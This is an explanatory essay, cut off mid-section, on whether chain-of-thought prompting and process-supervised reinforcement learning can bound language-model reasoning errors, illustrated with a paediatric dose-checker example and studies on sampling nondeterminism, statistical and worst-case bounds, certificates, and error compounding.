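# Chain-of-thought prompting and process-supervised reinforcement learning as remedies for unreliable LLM reasoning: what they do and do not guarantee

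## What is unreliable about language models' reasoning, and what would count as a guarantee?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. By continuing text, it can answer questions, write code, work through mathematics or check a calculation. Much of what it produces is right, but its wrong answers tend to be as fluent and confident as its right ones, which makes them hard for a reader to tell apart.

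Chain-of-thought prompting and process-supervised reinforcement learning are two prominent remedies for unreliable reasoning in language models. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user gives the model instructions or worked examples that get it to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. In process-supervised reinforcement learning, developers train the model with rewards for good individual steps, not only for a right final answer. Both have raised test scores. Whether either can put a limit on how often a model is wrong is a separate question, and the answer depends on where the errors come from and what sort of statement would count as a limit.

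### One token at a time

A language model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program then chooses a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is e^(z_i/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

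Suppose a model is writing a dose in milligrams, and the only serious candidates for the next token are "5", with a score of 2, and "50", with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12; at 0.5, they are 0.98 and 0.02. If "5" is the right dose, then at the higher setting about one run in eight on the same question produces a tenfold overdose. The error can also spread, because the model computes every later token from text that contains the wrong number.

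Setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token, does not completely remove the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The responses differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly alters the result, and a server changes that order according to how many users' requests it is processing together. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that the order no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were identical.

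*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates intentional randomness, which a designer introduces by choosing to sample, from implementation randomness, which comes from the hardware and software. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that implementation randomness had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on those with probabilities near 0 or 1.

Both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true, but it would be more harmful if the outputs diverged at the first digit of a dose. Perfect repeatability would not make an answer correct either. If the two scores in the dose example were swapped, a model at temperature zero would write the wrong dose, "50", every time.

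In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses in three cases of kidney injury between July and September 2025. Each of the six investigators also gave the same cases to a single chatbot three times, in fresh browser sessions. Recommended daily doses for the same patient differed by as much as 1,000%, so the highest was eleven times the lowest. Those chatbots are now more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate current models are, but current models still sample their answers. For a toddler of 10 kg, Claude correctly converted the clearance rate of the dialysis machine and applied standard equations for how the body removes the drug. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day without showing where the dose came from, although the literature supported 800 to 1,200 mg. Hambrick and colleagues think this appearance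 of rigour may be more dangerous than no answer.

### Changing the use of a model and changing the model

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute its scores. Inference is running the trained model. An inference-time method changes the model's input or how its output is used, without changing the parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency are both inference-time methods. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer.

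*Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* tested a language model that recommended doses of tacrolimus, a drug that keeps the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to forbid departures from the dosing protocol and require the model to verify the current dose first. Adherence to the protocol rose from 73% to nearly 92% in simulated cases, and the share of repeated cases with identical output rose from 77% to 87%. These are large gains from a change of wording, but output still differed in 13% of repeated cases.

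Training-time methods change the model's parameters, and the most important one here is reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, a reward is a number that scores the result, and each learning update makes well-rewarded actions more probable. For a language model, the policy is the model itself and the actions are the tokens it writes. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through one update of a common kind. The model writes four solutions to the same mathematics problem, and an automatic checker gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.625. Subtracting it from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.41, gives +0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and +0.91. The update then changes the parameters so that the tokens of the two correct solutions become more likely, those of the wrong solution much less likely, and those of the half-right solution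 slightly less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The rewards in this example score whole solutions, whereas process supervision scores individual steps. Developers can use step scores in training, or at inference to pick the best of several finished answers. A reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of thought by default, often combines training and inference. Its developers train it to reason at length, and answering each question then takes more computation.

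The distinction can be expressed in the formalism of *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026), which treats a model as a family of probability distributions over responses, one for each possible query. Breaking a task into steps or adding a verification loop changes the queries and what a program does with the responses, while training changes the distributions themselves. In both cases the output is still drawn from a distribution, so any guarantee must be about such draws or about something that checks them afterwards.

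### Four claims about a dose checker

A hospital might want a language model to read each child's prescription and report whether the dose is acceptable. If the vendor calls the model reliable, that could mean at least four different things.

A guarantee could mean a measured error rate, the share of wrong answers on a particular test. In August 2025, Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, wrote 60 paediatric cases, planted a single medication error in half of them, and asked four chatbots to find the errors. The best, Microsoft Copilot, was right on 52 of the 60 in English, an error rate of 13%. When they repeated the test two weeks later, 90% of Copilot's responses were the same.

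A figure like this describes only the cases tested, at the time they were tested. Those cases had complete information and never more than one error. Abu-Farha and colleagues note that another team, testing other models on cases with several errors at once, measured accuracies between 16% and 51%. They also cite an earlier report that GPT-4o was 100% accurate in paediatric dosing, whereas it got 77% of their own English cases right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. A hospital could work around consistent failures by sending those prescriptions to a pharmacist.

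The vendor might instead offer a statistical bound, which applies to new inputs from a stated distribution as well as the test cases. If the 60 cases had been independent random draws from the prescriptions this hospital receives, eight errors would support the statement, with 95% confidence, that the error rate across all such prescriptions is below about 23%. (The 95% means that the method would give too low a bound in at most one sample out of twenty.) The bound is well above the observed 13% because the test had only 60 cases, and smaller tests give much looser bounds. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, compared three models with 101 nurses on nine questions. Even if a model answered all nine correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 28% at the same confidence.

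The bound holds only if the test cases are drawn at random from the cases the checker will face in use. The cases of Abu-Farha and colleagues do not meet this condition, because the researchers composed them and put errors in half, a larger share than in a real hospital's prescriptions. Even a bound that holds at first can fail later, when the hospital opens a neonatal ward or the vendor updates the model. The bound also limits only the average error rate. A checker that is wrong 1% of the time overall could be wrong about every premature infant, if premature infants are one patient in a hundred.

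Parents of a premature infant would want a worst-case bound, which covers every input in a class. For the dose checker it would read: whatever the prescription, so long as it belongs to this class, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 1%. The chance here concerns the model's own sampling, with the patient held fixed, whereas in the statistical bound it also concerns which patient happens to come through the door. Wang defines "bounded error" in this per-query sense. For every query the model must be right with probability at least 1/2 + η, where η is some fixed number above zero, and repeated calls must be independent. (A floor just above one half is enough because, given independence, a majority vote over many calls can then shrink the error as far as one likes.)

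Wang says flatly that language models fail this condition because they are open-ended systems without a fixed criterion of correctness. That reason is persuasive for essays but less so for the dose checker, since a hospital can fix the criterion by naming a reference book. Showing that the checker fails the condition therefore needs a further argument. Even with a fixed criterion, good test results don't establish the bound for every prescription unless the tests cover every prescription.

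Finally, the vendor could make no claims about the model and instead supply a certificate with each answer, which is extra material that lets someone else confirm that the answer is right. The model might return the dosing handbook entry it used, the child's weight and the multiplication. A short conventional program then looks up the entry, repeats the multiplication and rejects the answer if anything fails to match. If the program accepts the answer, the arithmetic is right and agrees with the handbook, even if the model is unreliable. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) also requires that checking an answer take less computation than any known way of working it out. Multiplying a weight by a dose hardly meets that standard, since the check repeats the whole calculation. Factoring a large number is a better example, because the factors are hard to find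 but easy to multiply together.

A certificate covers only what the checker checks. If the nurse typed the wrong weight, or the model picked the entry for the wrong disease, the program above will accept a harmful dose. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the model will produce one often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a design, Self-Proving Models, that separates what a certificate guarantees from how often the model produces one. A fixed verifier questions the model about each answer, and its protection against accepting a false answer has to hold against any model, including one built to deceive it. The trained model's rate of convincing the verifier is only an average over a distribution of inputs. In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean serve as the verifier, accepting a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

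### What a bounded error assurance needs

A bounded error assurance is a justified statement that the chance of a wrong answer is at most a given number for a stated class of inputs. If the statement lacks a definition of error, a class of inputs, a number or a justification, it cannot be tested or relied on.

Error is hard to define, because the same answer can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Hambrick and colleagues compared the chatbots' antibiotic doses with both their own consensus reading of the research literature and a drug reference that hospitals commonly use. Claude agreed with the literature 69% of the time and with the drug reference 28% of the time, so the same answers had an error rate of either 31% or 72%, depending on the standard.

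Wang states the same requirement formally by defining a task as a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a score function that rates each output, and a probability distribution over the inputs. Changing only the distribution makes it a different task, so an assurance about one hospital's prescriptions does not automatically cover another's, which may be distributed differently.

A measured error rate is not a guarantee on its own, because it comes with no justification for applying it to the next case. A statistical bound is a guarantee if the sampling was sound, and a worst-case bound is one if someone can prove it. A certificate provides a guarantee only for the answers that the checker accepts.

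Aviation regulation shows what a full guarantee would require. The United States rule for the systems of large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), requires that each catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. Rabanser and colleagues give the target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has sections on calculating the average probability of failure per flight hour and on justifying the assumptions, data sources and techniques behind the calculation, so a manufacturer must show the regulator how it reached its figure.

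Aviation regulators require a guarantee because passengers cannot inspect the software and a crash cannot be undone. The same reasoning applies to much of medicine. A checker that is right 99% of the time and reviews 1,000 prescriptions a day gets ten wrong on average, and the tired junior doctor who reads its results may be the person least able to notice the errors.

Most everyday uses of a language model don't need a guarantee. Someone who asks for ten possible titles wants them to differ and will discard nine, and Hambrick and colleagues grant that random output is an advantage for such work. Someone who has a model draft a letter reads it before sending it and is the person best placed to catch a mistake, which wastes only a minute. The same model would need a guarantee if a clinic let it send dosing instructions to patients without anyone reading them first.

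## How does chain-of-thought prompting work, and how much does it help?

Chain-of-thought prompting began as a change to few-shot prompting, in which users of early large language models got better answers by opening the prompt with a few solved questions of the same type. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added intermediate steps to the solutions. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only "The answer is 11." The chain-of-thought version works out that the two cans hold six balls and adds 5 and 6 before stating the answer. Both prompts then ask about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. After the ordinary example, the model answered 27. After the worked one, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and correctly answered 9.

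PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% to 56.9% correct on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems, when its prompt included eight handwritten worked examples. Models with fewer than roughly 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which lowered their scores. The method also did little or nothing for problems that take only one step to solve.

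Wei and colleagues then read a sample of the reasoning written by another large model, LaMDA. The reasoning was sound in 48 of the 50 cases with a correct final answer. Of the 50 chains that led to a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, apart from a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or a single missing step. The other 54% contained serious misunderstandings.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They wrote "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. To get a final answer, they gave the model the question and the resulting text, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". The accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompting with eight worked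 examples did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but someone has to write those examples for each kind of task.

These models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The improvement still needs explaining, because neither method changes the model's parameters. It came entirely from the text in the model's context, including the reasoning the model had just written.

### More operations in sequence

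Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. The model can therefore perform only a fixed number of sequential operations before it produces its next token, however long the question is. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token becomes input to the bottom of the stack, where the model can build on it.

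To tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a person can read along it and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1, which takes as many small sequential steps as there are symbols. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that no choice of parameters lets a transformer answer this question directly once the string is long enough, if the transformer has a fixed number of layers and rounds each intermediate result to a fixed number of digits. The proof shows that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, and telling odd from even is a classic example of a problem outside it. AC⁰ contains the problems that a network of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when its number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and its number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial.

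If the same kind of transformer can write T tokens before it answers, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The proof goes through the circuit one gate at a time:

1. Number the gates so that each depends only on inputs and earlier gates.
2. Store, at each position in the text, what type of gate comes next and which two earlier values it needs.
3. Use attention, the part of a transformer that copies information from one position to another, to fetch those two values.
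4. Compute the gate, write the result as the next token, and repeat.

If the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the steps add nothing that a circuit with a fixed number of layers could not already do. There are few enough possible sequences of written tokens that such a circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) study transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. They also find that the benefit of chain of thought depends on the number of steps. For an input of n tokens, about log n steps add little. About n steps let a transformer imitate any finite-state machine, a procedure that reads the input once and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. If the number of steps can be any polynomial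 in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that, with no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

Chain-of-thought reasoning can require a lot of text. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length. An input of 1,000 tokens would then need roughly a million tokens of reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

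All these theorems depend on idealised conditions. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, and the list of numbers representing each token must grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions need attention that weights all selected positions equally and never lets a position attend to itself, along with a slightly more general normalisation step than real transformers use. Their claim that transformers are less capable when they answer directly also assumes standard conjectures in complexity theory, such as that TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of shallow circuits, are different.

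There is a larger gap between what a transformer could compute and what a trained one does compute. The negative results also apply to trained models, because if no parameters let a transformer of this kind tell odd from even on long strings, training cannot find any. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their own work does not directly imply that transformers can learn to use the steps effectively. The hand-built transformer in such a proof is guaranteed to answer correctly on every input, but nobody builds commercial models that way, and the theorems provide no way to check how close a trained model comes to that guarantee.

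There is some evidence that training can find such parameters, at least for small puzzles. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to track the order of five objects through a long series of shuffles. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five positions. Models that wrote out the order after every shuffle solved the task, provided they had more than a minimum number of layers. The written orders also gave these models more information to learn from. To control for this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate orders but did not feed the orders back in as input, and those models did worse. However, the researchers had designed the right steps in advance and trained each model on a single puzzle.

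For large models the evidence is less direct. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what happens inside models during reasoning, describes the discovery of "iteration heads", parts of the attention mechanism that pick up the last intermediate result from the written text and carry it into the next step.

Two older experiments by Wei and colleagues fit the same account. In the first, they prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots gave the model extra tokens to compute with, but accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the model needs to write intermediate results back into its input. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they pass no result on to the next step. In the second experiment, models gave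 the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, and accuracy was again about the same as with no reasoning. If the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples helped only by helping the model recall relevant knowledge, it should have worked in either order.

### Familiar problems in place of an unfamiliar one

A limit on sequential operations is a poor explanation for short problems. Multiplying 7 by 26 takes few enough steps for a model with dozens of layers, but the model may have seen very few products of that size in training and many more smaller ones.

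Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, use this very product as their example. They imagine a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplications by ten and additions. The question 7 × 26 is new to it. Written out in steps, the question becomes four that are not new:

- 7 × 2 = 14
- 14 × 10 = 140
- 7 × 6 = 42
- 140 + 42 = 182

The last line is the answer, and at no point did the model have to do anything unlike its training. Zhang and colleagues turn this into an inequality. For questions that a correct chain would answer, the model's expected error is at most the sum of two terms. One is the error it would make on the final question if all the earlier steps were right, which here means the error in adding 140 and 42. This term is small when the final questions resemble the training data, and that is where the benefit comes from. The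 other term is the cost of reaching the wrong final question. If the model had written 7 × 6 = 48, it would have gone on to add 140 and 48, and perfect addition would have given 188. (Such errors can also build up over a long chain.)

Zhang and colleagues' inequality assumes a rule for splitting up the question that is fixed in advance, but a real model must also find a useful way to split it. The split is familiar for long multiplication, since schoolbooks contain many examples, but there may be no such standard procedure for choosing an antibiotic for a child on dialysis. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input, which is not true of models that sample their tokens.

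Pan and colleagues describe an experiment that supports the emphasis on familiarity. Researchers gave models planning problems about stacking blocks, with worked examples in the prompt. The examples helped only when they closely matched the test problems, and the benefit faded quickly as the problems became more complex than the examples. A model that had learned a general method for stacking blocks should have done better.

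The two explanations are compatible, and both suggest that the gains will be largest on problems that break down into many small, standard operations. They give much less reason to expect a gain on a question that depends on knowing one fact.

### Where the gains are

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* by reviewing 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1% without it.

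The published papers might have favoured tasks where the method works, so Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. They used no worked examples in the main tests and always took each model's most probable next token. The average accuracies were as follows.

| Type of question | Direct answer (%) | With chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
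| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Even on knowledge questions, most of the gain came from mathematics. Much of the gain was on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Sprague and colleagues separated the questions with an equals sign, either in the question or in the model's output, from those without one. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain.

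The averages also don't show that some models do worse on some tasks with chain-of-thought prompting. On questions that require combining facts from several texts, one large Qwen model fell from 69.0% to 56.3% when it reasoned first. On a puzzle about assigning people to teams, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 63.2% to 80.4%, but several other models did worse than when they answered directly. Pan and colleagues report a study of tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate, such as certain trick riddles. Chain-of-thought prompting substantially lowered models' accuracy on these tasks too. Adding the instruction to every prompt is therefore likely to make some answers worse.

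Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which of the two the written steps improve. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan (a Python program for mathematics, logical formulas for logic puzzles). They then compared three ways of getting an answer from the plan: the model stated it at once, the model worked through the plan step by step, or an ordinary program (a Python interpreter or an automatic theorem prover) ran the plan. On many of the datasets, the plan alone did not account for most of the gain, and working through it step by step added more. But the ordinary program beat the model's step-by-step work in most settings, and Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers.

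Chain of thought therefore helps the dose checker most with arithmetic, such as multiplying a dose per kilogram by a child's weight, which a conventional program does better. Finding the right handbook entry takes knowledge and judgement, where the measured gains are small. In Hambrick and colleagues' dialysis case, Claude got the conversions right but the dose wrong. Having a program do the arithmetic would remove calculation errors, but it would not fix a plan that starts from the wrong entry.

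Sprague and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gains may differ for current models. Chain-of-thought answers also use more computation than direct ones, and Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for example by combining direct answers to several prompts. By that standard, even the 0.7-point advantage outside mathematics and logic overstates the benefit.

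### What counts as a direct answer

Each of these gains is a difference between two accuracies, and the accuracy of direct answers is hard to establish because it can change with the wording of the prompt. Kojima and colleagues' results for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge, were an early sign of this. They used two different phrases to draw out the final answer. "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the other. Changing the phrase moved the accuracy of direct answers by more than 40 points and the accuracy with reasoning by only 2.5.

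Direct answers are also hard to measure because models often write out their reasoning even when asked for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they checked, nothing prevented models from doing this, so the supposedly direct answers could already contain some of the reasoning whose effect the researchers wanted to measure.

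They tested every model on every question in three ways. For the chain-of-thought condition, they used Kojima and colleagues' sentence. For what they call the requested baseline, they asked for only the final answer, without any working. For the forced baseline, they started the model's reply with the opening of the answer and allowed at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for working. In their example, a Qwen model answering an algebra question wrote 84 tokens, including working, when they requested a direct answer. When they forced one, it wrote 12 tokens and got the answer wrong. With chain-of-thought prompting, it wrote 218 tokens and got it right.

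The main experiment tested 29 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), each with up to 35 billion parameters. The models answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles of logic and language), under 24 random variations of the prompt's wording and layout. Ariel and colleagues counted a requested answer as long if it was longer than 16 tokens. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on each mathematics benchmark and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, some models never gave a long answer and others always did. Even when the researchers explicitly told the models not to show their working, about one in three answers was still long.

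A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning, since a model may only be restating the question. The researchers had a language model check 2,525 of the answers for reasoning, and it agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. It found a step of reasoning in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the short ones. The reasoning made a large difference to accuracy. When models were asked for the answer alone on MATH-500 but answered at length, they were right 38.0% of the time. That is closer to the 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers to the same questions than to the 17.7% for forced answers.

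The clearest case was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. It was the most accurate in mathematics of all the models tested. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its MATH-500 score by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 points over the forced one. The corresponding gains were 8.0 and 16.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, and 1.4 and 6.1 points on GSM8K.

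The arithmetic behind the gap is simple. Let C be the accuracy with chain of thought, R the accuracy of requested answers and F the accuracy of forced ones. The two gains are C − R and C − F. Since C is the same in both, the whole 13.3-point difference on MATH-500 comes from the direct answers. Now let w be the share of requested answers that are long, and suppose that long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then R = wC + (1 − w)F, and it follows that

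C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so only about a fifth of the 16.0 points, or 3.4 points, should remain against the requested baseline. This is close to the measured 2.7. With its reasoning mode switched off, the model still reasoned, but did so in the answer.

Which figure to use depends on the question. A company that asks Qwen4-Max for the final answer can expect to gain about 2.7 points on questions like these by asking for steps instead. For a researcher who wants to know how much written reasoning contributes to the model's accuracy, 16.0 points is the better estimate, although Ariel and colleagues acknowledge that starting a reply for a model and cutting it short can disturb the answer in other ways. A hospital that needs a limit on errors can use neither figure, because its risk depends on how often the final answer is wrong. A 16-point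 gain could take a model from 50% to 66% accuracy or from 83% to 99%.

The choice of baseline also changes which models appear to benefit. When Ariel and colleagues compared the 29 models in pairs, switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five (18% on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500). This may explain some old disagreements about whether strong or weak models gain more. Among the open-weight models on MATH-500, 10 extra points of direct accuracy was associated with about 11 extra points of gain over the forced baseline and almost none over the requested one. Models that reason without being asked appear to have little to gain because they already get most of the benefit.

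When the researchers gave models a few-shot prompt of five GSM8K questions with answers but no working, accuracy fell by 5.67 points under the requested baseline and rose by 2.87 points under the forced one. The examples cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. They apparently taught the models to be brief, and when the models had been free to reason, brevity lowered accuracy more than the examples otherwise raised it.

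Such reversals can lead a team to use chain of thought on the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues imagine a team that can use it on only a third of its models and picks those with the largest gains. If the team measures gains against forced answers but then runs the remaining models with a plain request, it loses 13.08 points of possible gain per chosen model on MATH-500, compared with measuring against requested answers from the start. Multiplying each forced gain by 1 − w removes most of the loss in mathematics, and the team can estimate w by counting tokens, without knowing the right answers.

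The correction failed on HotpotQA, where the answers are often long names, so length is no longer a sign of reasoning. The tests used only English prompts that asked for the final answer in a box. When the experiment was repeated on six larger models, of up to 675 billion parameters, switching the baseline reversed 9 of 45 pairs, again about one in five.

### Models that reason by default

The current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default because their developers trained them to, and Ariel and colleagues report that these models no longer accept a request with reasoning switched off. Evaluators therefore have no ready-made direct answer to compare with the reasoned one. They can ask the model for a direct answer, though it may reason anyway, or try to force one by writing the start of the reply themselves. Reports of a gain for a flagship model therefore need to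 include how the direct answers were obtained and how many of them were long.

Telling a model to think step by step now adds little for users. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that reasoning models gained only marginally from the instruction and took 20% to 80% longer to answer. Models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Ariel and colleagues object that such comparisons understate the gain from reasoning when a model reasons unprompted in the baseline. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure the value of written reasoning, but users still gain little from asking a model to reason when it would have done so anyway.

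Because answers vary more, a model's average accuracy can rise even as it becomes less dependable on some questions that it used to get right every time and now gets right only most of the time.

Prompting is still useful for specifying which steps the model should work through. The rewritten prompt for tacrolimus dosing, for example, required the model to verify the current dose first. A reasoning model might not check the dose unprompted, so a hospital that knows which check matters can write it into the prompt. The model may still skip the check or get it wrong, so the hospital would need another way to confirm that the check took place.

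## Do errors build up along a chain of reasoning?

Writing out more steps lets a model do more intermediate work, but it also creates more chances for mistakes. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 500 steps, the chance is below 1%.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, made a version of this argument at a New York University debate in March 2023. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that a model takes its own output back in as input. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) traces similar reasoning to *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) and disputes it. The odds look worse still when the argument is applied to single tokens. Even at 99.99% accuracy per token, a text of 10,000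 tokens would have less than a 37% chance of containing no error.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) states the two assumptions behind the arithmetic: every step has the same, independent chance of error, and the model never corrects itself. If p is the accuracy of each step, the chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. It falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times as long, so the formula behind LeCun's argument can also support optimism. High reliability is still hard to assure, because keeping wrong answers below 1% over 100 steps allows only about one error in 10,000 steps.

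Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance.

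Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Models got the hundredth turn wrong more often when more of their past answers were wrong, and this held even for models with over 200 billion parameters. For these models the simple formula is too optimistic, because one error makes the next more likely. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right instead of continuing the text as it began. These models also worked out each new turn without referring back to their old answers.

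### Errors that a model can repair

The usual reply to the compounding argument is that a wrong step need not ruin the answer, contrary to the argument's second assumption, because a model can detect and correct the mistake. For example, reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" and then redo a step.

Suppose that a chain is always either on track or in error. At each step, a chain that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.01, and a chain that is in error gets back on track with probability 0.5. If e is the chance of being in error now, the chance after one more step is

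0.01 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × e.

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error into a correct chain and a 50% chance of repairing a chain that is in error. If every chain starts out correct, the expected share in error is 1% after one step, 1.49% after two and 1.73% after three. It levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), just under 2%, and is the same after 10,000 steps as after 100. Without repair, 63% of chains would be in error after 100 steps.

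More generally, if a is the chance of going wrong at each step and b is the chance of repairing an existing error, the chance of being in error settles at a/(a + b). Repair therefore matters as much as accuracy. With a at 0.01, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.05 would leave about 17% of long chains in error, and lowering it to 0.01 would leave half of them in error.

The example assumes that every error has the same chance of repair, which is optimistic. Suppose the model never detects one error in ten, perhaps because it has produced a false fact that fits everything around it. These errors build up as in the original argument, at a rate of about one per thousand steps, and would spoil roughly 9% of chains of 100 steps and more than 60% of chains of 1,000. Repair also has to come before anyone acts on the mistake, because correcting the reasoning can't undo a wrong dose that an agent has already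 sent to a patient.

### How far a small error can spread

Zhang and colleagues make the question precise with the inequality they illustrated with 7 × 26. Its first term, the oracle-trajectory risk, is the error on the correct last question (an oracle is an imaginary source of right answers). Its second term, the trajectory-mismatch risk, is the error added by reaching a wrong last question. If errors build up, they do so in the second term.

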